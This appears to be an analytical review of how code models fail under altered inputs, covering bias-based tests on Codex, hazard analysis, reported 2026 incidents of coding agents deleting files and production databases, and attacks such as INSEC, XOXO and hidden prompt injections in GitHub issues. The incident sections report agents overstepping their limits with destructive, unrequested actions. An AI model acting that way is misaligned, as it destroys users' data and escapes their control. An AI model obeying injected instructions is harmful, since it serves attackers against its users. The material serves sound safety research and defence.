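More capable models usually solve more problems after their input is changed, because they solve more problems overall. In ReCode, the average worst-case score rose from 17.4% to 21.7% between the 2-billion and 16-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen. The share of problems whose result changed in either direction also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%. A weak model solves few problems to begin with, so it can look stable by failing both before and after the change.

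The relative drop is the more informative figure here. When Mouselinos and colleagues removed function names from HumanEval, Codex lost about 10% of its pass@1 score and the much weaker 6-billion-parameter CodeGen lost about 30%. When they removed the keywords as well, the losses were 51% and 56%. Codex could largely do without the name as long as the description was complete, but it was nearly as vulnerable as CodeGen once both the name and the keywords were gone.

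Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best among the newer models in *Chain-of-Code Collapse* and was also one of the steadiest. It lost one problem when storytelling was added and five when irrelevant constraints were added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved nearly as many of the original problems, lost 49 and 64. If that result is not an artefact of the experiment, two models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how much those scores depend on the benchmark's wording, and only testing altered versions would show this.

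## Inputs that expose foreseeable failures

To test for a foreseeable failure, researchers first predict a particular mistake from a model's training or intended use, then write prompts that should bring it out. If accuracy falls, they check whether the wrong programs contain the predicted mistake, because a model can also fail for unrelated reasons. Rewording a task can also reveal that a model fails, but researchers usually learn how it fails only afterwards.

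### Continuing someone else's bugs

The 2021 Codex paper contains an early example. Codex learned to write code by predicting how files on GitHub continue. Chen and colleagues reasoned that such a model acts more as if it were trying to continue the prompt than to help the user. They therefore expected it to follow confused code with confused code, and insecure code with insecure code, even when it could write better code.

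To test this, they took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each, with mistakes such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character. Most of these programs ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. Prompts with examples showed Codex three solved problems, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy, and then a new problem. Some prompts added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs, and others had no solved examples.

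Codex passed the tests less often when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a comment with an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so it could write better code than it did by default.

Chen and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which is that buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that they confuse the model. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen bugs that are common there. That is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't settle the question, because they counted how many programs failed and didn't check whether the new bugs resembled the ones in the examples. Prompts with correct but strangely written examples would have been a useful control.

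### Whether so predictable a failure is misalignment

Chen and colleagues called this result misalignment. They define a model as misaligned if it outputs one thing when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can distinguish the situations in which users want each. Good evidence supports the first capability, since the same model wrote better code after correct examples. For the second, they assumed that a little more training would teach the model to detect an instruction to write correct code.

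The result is hardly surprising given how Codex was trained, and this led to an argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the experiment because he expected dangerous AI systems to be similar, in that they will "know" how to do what people want but won't be "motivated" to do it. A commenter objected that this wording suggests an agent with goals. The commenter considered models like GPT-3 and Codex closer to simulators of whatever process produces a text, so continuing buggy code with buggy code is the intended behaviour, and skilled users write their prompts accordingly.

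Shah replied that he didn't care what the model was trained for, only whether it solved his problem. Otherwise, he argued, the well-known cases of AI systems exploiting a badly specified reward wouldn't count as misalignment either, since those systems also did what their training encouraged. The commenter answered that those cases are subtle, while anybody could predict this one after a short explanation of Codex. Shah didn't think obviousness was relevant, because a superintelligent machine that cared only about making paperclips would obviously be bad and we would still call it misaligned. The commenter eventually accepted the term.

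If misalignment means a mismatch with what the user wants, Shah is right, and a failure we expected still counts as misalignment. But both sides expected the same output from Codex, so the case for testing it doesn't depend on who is right. The commenter also suggested that a model without motivations has an advantage, because users can change its behavior by changing the prompt. The experiment only partly supports this. Correct examples improved the code, but a plain instruction barely did, and programmers can't replace a bug they haven't noticed with a correct example.

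### Four predictions borrowed from psychology

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, added the check on the output that the Codex experiment lacked. They took their hypotheses from cognitive biases, the systematic errors in human judgement that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. The biases only suggested which failures to test for, and the method doesn't require models to think like people. Most of the experiments used Codex, and some also used a version of CodeGen with 6.2 billion parameters.

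People give different answers to the same question when it comes with different irrelevant details, which is called the framing effect. Jones and Steinhardt predicted that a model would likewise copy irrelevant material from its prompt. Before each HumanEval problem, they inserted an unrelated function whose whole body was a single line. These are the results for Codex, which solved 32.9% of the problems without the extra function:

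| Line in the unrelated function | Problems solved | Programs containing that line | Same, without the extra function |
|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 91.7% | 1.4% |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 92.7% | 9.7% |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 65.6% | 11.5% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 62.2% | 0.0% |

The last two columns make this convincing because they show that Codex got worse in the predicted way. CodeGen did much the same, falling from 25.6% to between 1.5% and 11.0%. The models' behavior is partly defensible, since a file that begins with an unfinished placeholder may well contain more placeholders. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge that likely text can differ from what the user wants here. This again matches the Codex paper's prediction, with a much larger effect.

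Their second prediction came from anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just heard. Before the problem, they put a similar but wrong function that began with the first few lines of the correct solution and then printed its inputs instead of completing the solution. The prompt also gave Codex the same first lines for the real function. Adding the wrong function lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 29.9% with one such line, and from 70.9% to 40.0% with seven.

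Two controls narrow down the cause. With one line, Codex copied the wrong function in full 39% of the time, but 61% of its programs contained that function's loop, so many had mixed the two functions. Jones and Steinhardt also gave the functions different names, in case the shared name was responsible, and got nearly identical results. Their full results qualify the claim that the wrong function always lowers accuracy, because it did so only when the two functions started the same way. When the prompt contained none of the solution, Codex scored 34.1% with the wrong function and 32.9% without it.

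The third experiment tested whether a model gives the familiar answer to an unfamiliar question, much as people overestimate how common something is if examples come to mind easily. Programmers often square numbers and then add them, and less often add them and then square the total. On 12 combinations of operations, Codex's accuracy fell from 50% to 17% when the request had the less familiar order. In three quarters of the cases where switching the order caused an error, Codex wrote the familiar version instead. The sample is small, and Jones and Steinhardt conjectured which order is more common on GitHub without counting.

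Jones and Steinhardt also worried that Codex had trouble with commands such as "write a function that…", which are rare in real code, so they repeated the test with a descriptive comment under the function's name. Accuracy rose to 54.1%, but Codex still replaced the unfamiliar order with the familiar one in 27.2% of its errors and never did the reverse.

Finally, people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one, and Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex for a similar error. They asked it for functions whose names conflicted with the task, such as one that adds its inputs but is called `product_plus_2`. All 90 requests were built from simple tasks that Codex solved without the conflicting name, so the starting accuracy was 100% by design. Adding the name cut accuracy to about 4.5%, wherever the name appeared in the prompt, and between 52% and 80% of the programs did what the name suggested.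 The requests are odd but not contradictory, because a function's name doesn't determine what it does.

### A program that deletes the wrong files

If Codex simplifies hard requests, it might simplify a condition that protects someone's data. In their most worrying experiment, Jones and Steinhardt tested this by asking it for a program that deletes every file that imports all the packages on a list. A simpler program would check for any of the packages, or for only the first, and would delete files the user wanted to keep.

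Codex wrote a correct program 90% of the time when the list had one or two packages, but at least 80% of its programs would have deleted the wrong files when the list had three or more. As the list grew, Codex increasingly checked only for the first package, as one would expect if it was doing an easier task instead.

A change in the requests' wording may have contributed to the sharp change in results between two packages and three. According to the appendix by Jones and Steinhardt, requests with two packages asked for files that import "both", while longer ones asked for files that import "all of" the list. Asking for "all of" two packages would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the number of packages. The growing reliance on the first package doesn't have this problem, because the wording stayed the same from three packages to six.

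Jones and Steinhardt again replaced the command with a descriptive comment as a control, under a function called `delete_all_with_libraries`. Codex still wrote many programs that deleted files that imported any of the listed packages. It also produced more harmless failures, such as endless import statements that never did anything. An ordinary accuracy score would count both kinds of failure equally, although only the first destroys data. Jones and Steinhardt published the prompts despite some risk of misuse.

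### Listing failures before release

A developer about to release a product needs a more systematic source of hypotheses than cognitive biases. Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices use hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong, what would trigger it and how bad it would be. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI adapted the method for Codex.

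Researchers assessing the risks of Codex started by testing what it could do. Engineers normally know a system's abilities before they assess its risks, but nobody knew the abilities or typical failures of code-generating models well enough. Codex could handle two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. Its output also depended heavily on function names, existing comments and sometimes a single word of the prompt.

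They then looked for hazards in several areas, including applications, alignment, product design and law. Each hazard got a severity from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to E, and the combination determined what OpenAI should do:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Review |
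| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Review | Review |
| 4: minor | Review | Review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means stopping and fixing the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means upper management must decide whether to accept the risk, and "review" means the risk is acceptable after management has looked at it.

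One entry is the failure from the Codex paper. A programmer working in Copilot enters code with an accidental bug, Copilot adds more defects, and the finished product exposes its users' data. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 2B, meaning unacceptable. They proposed automatic code analysis, further training and better documentation, which they expected to reduce the rating to 2C. To check this, they proposed attacking the system themselves and having people evaluate its output.

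The ratings are less precise than they look. There was little data on how often anything went wrong, so the probabilities were informed guesses, and Khlaaf and colleagues call the effect of each remedy an open question. The exercise is useful because it connects a hazard to a trigger, a remedy and a test before anybody gets hurt. But it was specific to a tool that only suggested code, so the published hazards, a selection from a longer list, understandably don't include a model deleting its user's data. The analysis needed redoing once models could run commands.

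### Whether newer models make the same mistakes

Codex and CodeGen are several generations old, and some of their errors may have disappeared. The evidence on cognitive biases in general is mixed. The survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) cites research in which GPT-3 made intuitive errors that ChatGPT and GPT-4 overcame. But in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found every bias in at least some of them. Their tests used decision-making scenarios rather than programming.

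For code, the closest comparison is Le, Nguyen and Nguyen's study, in which misleading names lowered a small reasoning model's score by 12 points. A conflicting name lowered Codex's score by more than 95 points. The tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that newer models depend less on names.

The deletion error has become more serious because a coding agent can write and run the command before anyone has read it. In 2022, Codex could write a program that deleted the wrong files, but a person had to run it.

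### Agents that delete too much

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that simple requests like "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations. OpenAI had noticed that Codex agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made while the agents were working. It therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also built a test of whether the model preserves such edits.

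OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the absolute rates were low. In one internal case, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, shut down their running processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. OpenAI's explanation, quoted by nocode.tech, is that the model is overeager to finish and assumes that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

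Customers then had similar problems. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports from July 2026 about GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model. One user lost nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task. Another lost a production database, the live one that customers depend on, after the agent ran destructive tests without being asked. OpenAI explained that in some cases the agent had tried to change the setting that holds the home folder's location to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home folder by mistake. According to the summary site 0dev, OpenAI responded by telling the agent not to reuse such settings, improving its automatic checks on risky deletions and adding safety training.

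Agents built on other companies' models have caused similar damage:

- In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, adds that the agent ran on Claude Opus and that the backups went too.
- In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").
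- In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* puts this down to a type of folder that is really a link to another folder, so that emptying one can delete files elsewhere.

Incident reports show what kinds of damage agents cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 reports and found that 44% involved agents overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42% of reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. But the reports include deliberate exploits as well as accidents and leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent destroys something.

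Controlled tests can measure how often failures occur. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gave current coding agents ordinary programming, file and system tasks and recorded everything they did beyond the request. Agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. When asked to delete an irrelevant file, they sometimes removed the wrong one because they hadn't checked which other files depended on it. On system tasks, agents left behind unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs. Both percentages are maximums, so a typical agent did better.

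A benchmark needs some way to separate a nuisance, such as an unwanted test script, from a potential disaster, such as a deleted file. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) excludes trivial outcomes and counts others as unintended only if the user didn't ask for them, a careful agent could have done the task without them, they violate a normal safety expectation, and they come from a plausible misreading or overreach. For example, an agent asked to delete the temporary files it has generated should not also delete someone else's files from the same folder. The file-deletion programs that Codex wrote in 2022 would qualify under these rules.

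*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) shows how to bring out such failures with prompts that neither mention the hazard nor give safety advice. The agent is told that the disk is 95% full, or that a test system looks corrupted, and has to deal with it. Each task is worded in three ways so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing. These prompts resemble what real users write, whereas few users would ask for a function called `product_plus_2` that adds.

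### When a developer should have tested

A fair test of whether a failure was foreseeable is whether somebody could have written a test for it beforehand, not whether it seems obvious afterwards. That requires a reason to expect the mistake, a realistic request that would trigger it, and a way to recognise it in the output. The buggy-code failure meets this standard because the training method gave reason to expect it and the trigger was something programmers do every day. The case for the function with a misleading name is weaker because, although there was good reason to expect the mistake, the request was contrived.

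A developer can test for a kind of failure without predicting its exact cause. It was predictable that an agent with permission to delete would sometimes delete the wrong thing, even if perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have guessed that it would confuse a temporary folder with the user's home folder. A test that compares all the files before and after a task will catch this failure whatever the cause. But the prediction needs to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. Almost any accident would confirm that "the agent may do something harmful", so a developer can't use that prediction to decide what to test.

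OpenAI's case also shows that foreseeing a failure and testing for it may not be enough to prevent it. OpenAI had named the hazard in February 2026, trained against it and measured it, but users still lost their files in July. A failure too rare to show up in a test of ordinary sessions can still do a lot of damage. If an agent destroys something in one session out of 100,000, a product with a million sessions a day will produce ten such losses daily. Tests with a built-in hazard, like the full disk, make the failure common enough to study. The failure rate in those tests is a poor guide to the rate in everyday use, so a developer also needs tests of ordinary sessions.

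The more severe a possible failure is, the harder developers should look for it. OpenAI's scale from 2022 puts "system loss" in the highest category, which could reasonably include a wiped production database. Even a remote probability of a failure in that category is undesirable and needs a decision from upper management. A developer who applied the scale to coding agents would have had to test for destructive actions long before the first customer complained.

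The hardest question is how much responsibility moves to users who switch off the protections. According to Vaughan, every reported deletion by GPT-5.6 Sol happened with full access and no sandbox. Codex agents on a user's own computer run by default in a sandbox that prevents them from editing files outside the project, so it is a fair point in OpenAI's defence that these users had removed it.

But it is also foreseeable that people will remove safeguards. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off the confirmation before each command because it kept interrupting them. Their computers also held credentials for the company's production databases. Two of the agents each deleted a table there. The developers had meant to delete both tables, which were temporary, so no harm was done and the company didn't treat it as a security incident.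 Nothing in the set-up would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table instead. This is a single anonymised anecdote, so we can't infer from it how many teams work this way. But if an agent's developer offers a setting that turns off confirmations, it should run its deletion tests with that setting on.

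## Inputs built to defeat a model on an attacker's behalf

The failures described so far can happen without an attacker. In an attack, someone other than the user changes what the model reads in order to harm the user. Making the model fail at everything would not help the attacker, because programmers will stop using an assistant that suddenly writes broken code. The attacker needs a change that goes unnoticed and makes the model fail only on security-relevant code.

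Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2025) built an attack called INSEC around these requirements in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*. They contrast it with jailbreaking, where users try to make a chatbot break its own rules. Jailbreakers don't need to hide the prompt from anyone, so it can be long and strange, and they can search for a new one for every request. An attacker working through someone else's assistant needs a short input, prepared in advance, that works on requests the attacker has never seen.

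Jenko and colleagues consider earlier methods unsuitable by this standard. DeceptPrompt, which Wu, Liu and Xiao published in 2023, is also meant to make a model write code that works but is insecure. However, it is one of several methods that need either access to the model's internals or a computationally heavy search for each request. Such methods suit a developer testing a model better than an attacker.

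### Measuring security and correctness together

The vulnerability rate of a model G is the average share of its completions that are insecure:

$$\text{vulRate}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,s)\sim D_{\text{vul}}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{c\sim G(p,s)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{vul}}(p+c+s)\right]\right]$$

Here p is the code before a gap, s is the code after it, and c is what the model writes in between. The function 1_vul equals 1 if the finished program is insecure and 0 otherwise. D_vul contains only tasks that a programmer could complete either securely or insecurely. If a model completes two such tasks 100 times each, and 30 completions of the first and 50 of the second are insecure, its vulnerability rate is 40%. This rate applies only to such tasks, not to everything the model writes, since most code offers no opportunity for the weakness.

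The rate alone can mislead. A model that always returned an empty file would score a perfect zero, and an attack that ruined all of a model's code might reach a high rate but still fail because the victim would notice. Jenko and colleagues therefore also divide pass@k under attack by pass@k without it to measure the share of its correctness that the model keeps.

However, they measure correctness and the vulnerability rate on different tasks. Their results can show that the model still writes correct code for ordinary tasks under attack, but not that the insecure programs work correctly. A stricter evaluation would run both functional and security tests on the same program.

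### INSEC

The INSEC attack adds the same short comment to every request that the victim's editor sends to a completion service. The comment is meant to make the model introduce one chosen security weakness wherever the code allows it, and to have little effect elsewhere. Jenko and colleagues found the comments by repeatedly querying the model, without access to its internals. They withheld the comments from publication, but report that most make little sense to a human reader.

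The researchers tested the attack on 16 CWEs across five programming languages, with 12 tasks per CWE. They used a third of the tasks to find the comment, a third to tune the settings and a third for the final test, with 100 completions per test task. They checked the completions with CodeQL, a static analyser, which looks for weaknesses in code without running it. CodeQL can raise many false alarms in a broad search, but here they knew which weakness to look for. In a manual check of 50 samples, 98% of the vulnerabilities it reported were real. Each CWE has only four test tasks, so a single task can move its rate by 25 points, but the average over all 64 tasks is much steadier.

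INSEC raised the vulnerability rate by about 50 percentage points on average and by at most 60. The relative loss of correctness was below 22% for every model and close to zero for GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Finding a comment for the OpenAI model cost at most $5.80 per weakness.

The results varied widely by weakness. On CodeLlama-7B, an open model from Meta, the rate passed 90% for more than a third of the CWEs. For two others it didn't rise, because the model usually got them wrong even without an attack. CodeLlama kept 89% of its correctness on average, but attacks for some weaknesses reduced it by at least a quarter, while others barely reduced it. An attacker who can choose the weakness would therefore do better than the average.

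The correctness test was also fairly easy, because the model only had to fill in one missing line of a solved HumanEval problem rather than write the whole function. On code from real repositories, the similarity between the model's next line and the original fell by 8.1% on average. This suggests the victim wouldn't notice much, although similarity is a poor measure of correctness.

Comments optimised on one model also worked on another, but less well. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct had a vulnerability rate of 22% without an attack. Comments optimised on two open models, StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B, raised it to 55% and 59%, compared with 73% for comments optimised on GPT-3.5 itself. An attacker could therefore prepare the comments on a free model on their own computer, and a vendor that watches for suspicious series of queries could miss the preparation.

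These models are old. Copilot was the June 2024 version, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct dates from 2023, and the open models had between 3 and 15 billion parameters. Jenko and colleagues worry that more capable models may be even more vulnerable, because stronger models kept more of their correctness under attack. But the vulnerability rate didn't increase with ability. Direct attacks reached 80% on StarCoder-3B and 82% on CodeLlama-7B, both weaker than GPT-3.5.

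### XOXO

INSEC's attacker has to control the victim's requests. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who only has permission to change code in a project that the victim also works on. Coding assistants automatically add code from elsewhere in a project to the prompt, without identifying its author to the model or the user. The attacker renames variables or functions in the shared code. This doesn't change how the program behaves, so a reviewer has no reason to object, but the new names can change what the victim's assistant writes.

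In one demonstration, renaming a variable led Copilot to write a database search vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a search box. Copilot had written a safe version when the variable had its original name. The result was consistent across sessions, and GitHub has since fixed this case.

Štorek and colleagues then tested eight models on a larger scale. They gave each model a problem along with three solved problems from the same benchmark, and changed names only in the solved ones. On ordinary programming tasks, an attack succeeded if a model that had written a correct program now wrote one that failed a test. On security tasks, the new program had to pass every functional test and fail at least one security test, which is a stricter evaluation than INSEC's.

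Averaged over the models, the attacks succeeded on 84% of the ordinary tasks and 52% of the security tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 92% and 98% on two sets of ordinary tasks and 40% on the security tasks. For GPT-4.1, they were 82%, 41% and 50%, in the same order. The security set appears to have only 25 tasks, since the models' scores on it without an attack are all multiples of 4%. Claude's 40% is therefore four of the ten tasks it had solved, and GPT-4.1's 50% is six of twelve.

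These XOXO percentages aren't comparable with INSEC's. They leave out every task that the model failed without an attack, so they aren't vulnerability rates. They also count a task as broken if any one of many renamings works. The security attacks on Claude and GPT-4.1 took more than 4,000 queries per task on average, while INSEC's single comment had to work on tasks it wasn't optimised for. XOXO shows that a harmful renaming often exists for a given task, but not that an attacker could prepare one renaming to cover many tasks.

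Part of the effect may have little to do with the names themselves. As in ReCode, the models always chose the most probable next word, so almost any edit could have changed the output where two words were about equally probable. Trying names without guidance worked nearly as well as a guided search, and slightly better on one model's security tasks. With random sampling, the attack's success rate on one set of ordinary tasks rose from 51% to almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder. Some of that rise may be due to chance. Sampling the unaltered prompt equally often would show whether it is.

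The insecure programs are worrying because they look normal. In the three cases that Štorek and colleagues describe in detail, the model left out a check or made it too loose. Reviewers are less likely to notice a missing check than a suspicious line of code. One program stored a user's text in a web header without first rejecting line breaks, which lets an attacker forge part of the server's reply.

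### Models hardened against insecure code

One response is to train models to write secure code. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder fine-tunes it on secure examples, and PromSec repeatedly revises code and prompts until an analyser finds no more weaknesses.

They changed the comments and descriptions that each method receives. One change reversed any security advice, and another turned instructions into a beginner's informal questions. By the methods' original measures, reversed advice cut the share of secure programs by 13 percentage points for SVEN (from 93.7%) and by 8 for SafeCoder (from 89.0%), while PromSec's share appeared to rise from 88% to 95%.

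These measures counted security without checking whether the same programs worked. Tessa and colleagues therefore ran all three methods on a set of Python tasks whose tests check both:

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL, no attack | Secure and working, no attack | Secure and working, advice reversed | Secure and working, beginner's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
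| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Nearly all of PromSec's programs passed CodeQL's checks, but 60% of them didn't work. In one example, PromSec was supposed to write a function that creates an encryption key. It wrote a script that created a strong key but never defined the function, so any program that called the function would crash.

The table is stronger evidence that the methods are weak than that the attacks are powerful. All three methods performed poorly before any attack, and reversing the advice lowered SafeCoder's score by only 0.2 points. PromSec lost the most, about ten points. The underlying models, CodeGen, CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5, are also weak by current standards.

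Tessa and colleagues prefer a "consensus" score, which counts a program only if it passes CodeQL, a second analyser, GPT-4o and the tests. They report consensus scores between 3% and 17% under attack. Any program that passes all four checks must pass the tests, so the consensus score can't be higher than the test score. Yet SafeCoder's reported consensus score without an attack is 10.2%, compared with 3.0% on the tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus figures almost exactly match those from GPT-4o alone, so the test results are safer to use.

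Reversed advice is an attack if a stranger slipped it into the file, and a model that follows it has helped the attacker. But a model that omits input validation because the developer's own comment asked it to is following an instruction, however unwise.

### How prompt injection differs

Unlike a prompt injection, XOXO's renamed variables contain no instructions for the model. INSEC falls between the two because its comments work partly by exploiting the model's tendency to follow instructions, even when a person can't read the comments as instructions.

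An attacker may be able to defeat a model with plain-language instructions alone. Heibel and Lowd (2024), in *MaPPing Your Model*, added short instructions to programming prompts, asking models to include a specific flaw, such as making random numbers predictable. GPT-4o added the requested flaw at least 98% of the time. Its pass rate on HumanEval was 87.9% without the instructions and between 80.9% and 88.6% with them. Weaker models added the flaws less reliably. GPT-3.5 managed the most complicated flaw only 64% of the time, often because it left out half of it.

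Heibel and Lowd put the instructions in the user's own message, which a model is supposed to obey. The experiment shows how much damage an attacker can do by controlling that message, but it doesn't show that a model would obey the same text in a file it read.

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) comes closer to that case but has a similar problem. Munir and colleagues gave ten open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters unfinished web applications containing a comment that described an insecure feature. Between 77% and 92% of the completions had a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% on ordinary programming tasks. But the user's request told the model to complete everything the comments marked, and the comment was the main description of what the function should do, so a model that ignored it would have had little to write. The ordinary tasks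 also differed from the web applications, as they acknowledge, and may have offered fewer chances to go wrong. INSEC's comparison is cleaner because it uses the same tasks with and without the comment.

Prompt injection can make a coding agent write bad code and, if the agent runs commands, leak a password or approve a malicious change within minutes. INSEC and XOXO, by contrast, help the attacker only if the victim accepts the insecure code, ships it and leaves the weakness in place. Prompt injection also requires less access, since a public bug report may be enough.

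In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for text hidden from people viewing the page but visible to an agent. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 tried to use the agent for some other task, and eight tried to forge its verdict on an issue. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's own tools or output fields, so these attackers had studied the project first.

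In the one of the 43 that most resembles the attacks in this section, the owner of a small game bot had an agent build features that players requested. A player asked for a new command and, in hidden text, told the agent to make it also award him a million points and to conceal this from reviewers.

The census doesn't show how common INSEC or XOXO attacks are, because it didn't cover source code. Even if it had, a malicious renaming would have looked just like an innocent one. Some of the 43 may come from security researchers, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked.

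### Defences

Jenko and colleagues propose that vendors warn users about strings that recur unusually often, clean up prompts before the model reads them, and interrupt long series of similar queries. They didn't test the warnings or the interruptions, and the transfer results suggest that an attacker could partly avoid the latter. They did test several ways of treating the prompt, with discouraging results:

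- Adding a comment that asks for secure code lowered GPT-3.5's vulnerability rate under attack from 76% to 62%, still far above the normal 22%.
- Banning unusual characters made no difference. Comments restricted to plain English letters and symbols reached 73%, the same as before.
- Rejecting prompts that look improbable as text caught 89% of attacked prompts, but so many harmless requests failed too that the model kept less than 30% of its correctness. A threshold that spared all harmless requests caught no attacks.
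- Removing all comments would remove INSEC's comment too, but cost about 10% of correctness on ordinary tasks.

Jenko and colleagues reject removing comments because developers rarely accept worse code in exchange for security. They seem to dismiss this option too quickly, since a company writing payment software might accept worse code, at least for sensitive files. The vendor would have to remove the comments on its own servers, though, because a compromised editor could put one back.

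Developers can also scan the finished code. CodeQL flagged every insecure program counted in INSEC's final results, so a developer who ran the same checks would have caught them too. In practice, developers don't know which weakness to look for and often set up their analysers badly, and an attacker can choose a weakness that the analyser doesn't cover. When Munir and colleagues screened the insecure programs from their own experiment, the best single detector missed about a third.

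To defend against the XOXO attack, Štorek and colleagues suggest recording where each piece of context came from, or having the model process code from different authors separately. Replacing all descriptive names in the code with neutral ones should also stop the attack, but models rely on those names to write good code. They tested only one defence, training on attacked examples, and the attack still succeeded at least 87% of the time. The test used small classifiers that label code as vulnerable or safe, so it is weak evidence about large models that write programs.

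Training models to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources is, in principle, a more direct remedy for prompt injection. Heibel and Lowd recommend this, as do Munir and colleagues, but neither group tested it. Such training wouldn't help against XOXO, which contains no instruction to ignore. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed 18 defences and found that most stop less than half of sophisticated attacks that adapt to them.

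Simple defences can work because attackers don't always adapt to them. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but it carried out none once the hidden comments were stripped from the text. Stripping them loses little, because a person reading the page never sees them, but projects that use hidden comments to instruct their own agents would need another method. It also doesn't stop attacks that put their instructions in visible text. Detecting attacks by their content is much harder. A language model labelled 1,019 of the hidden texts as attacks, but only 32 of them were, and it put another 11 real attacks in a harmless category.

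### Which attackers are plausible

Gilmer and colleagues ask about the stop sign whether the attacker has an easier way to get the same result. For INSEC, the answer depends on the attacker's goal. Jenko and colleagues demonstrate it with a malicious editor plug-in, which they note can run any command with the user's permissions. An attacker who wanted passwords would use such a plug-in to steal them directly. INSEC makes more sense for someone who wants a weakness in the software that the victim ships to others, and wants it to look like an honest mistake. A dishonest reseller of model access is a more plausible attacker, because they may control only the requests and replies.

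An attacker using XOXO needs permission to change the project, a good guess about what a colleague will soon ask the model for, and a copy of the colleague's set-up to experiment on. Somebody with that much access could often write the insecure function himself, but with XOXO the flaw appears under the colleague's name. That might appeal to a patient insider, though Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that a renaming may stop working when the surrounding context differs.

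Prompt injection through a public bug report is a more plausible threat, because people are already trying it. The known attempts are rare and mostly crude, so the best evidence suggests that the threat is realistic but has had a low success rate so far. Researchers have succeeded much more often in demonstrations. Nakibly and Babo cite attacks on coding editors that worked up to 84% of the time. The researchers may have used better attacks, easier targets or both.

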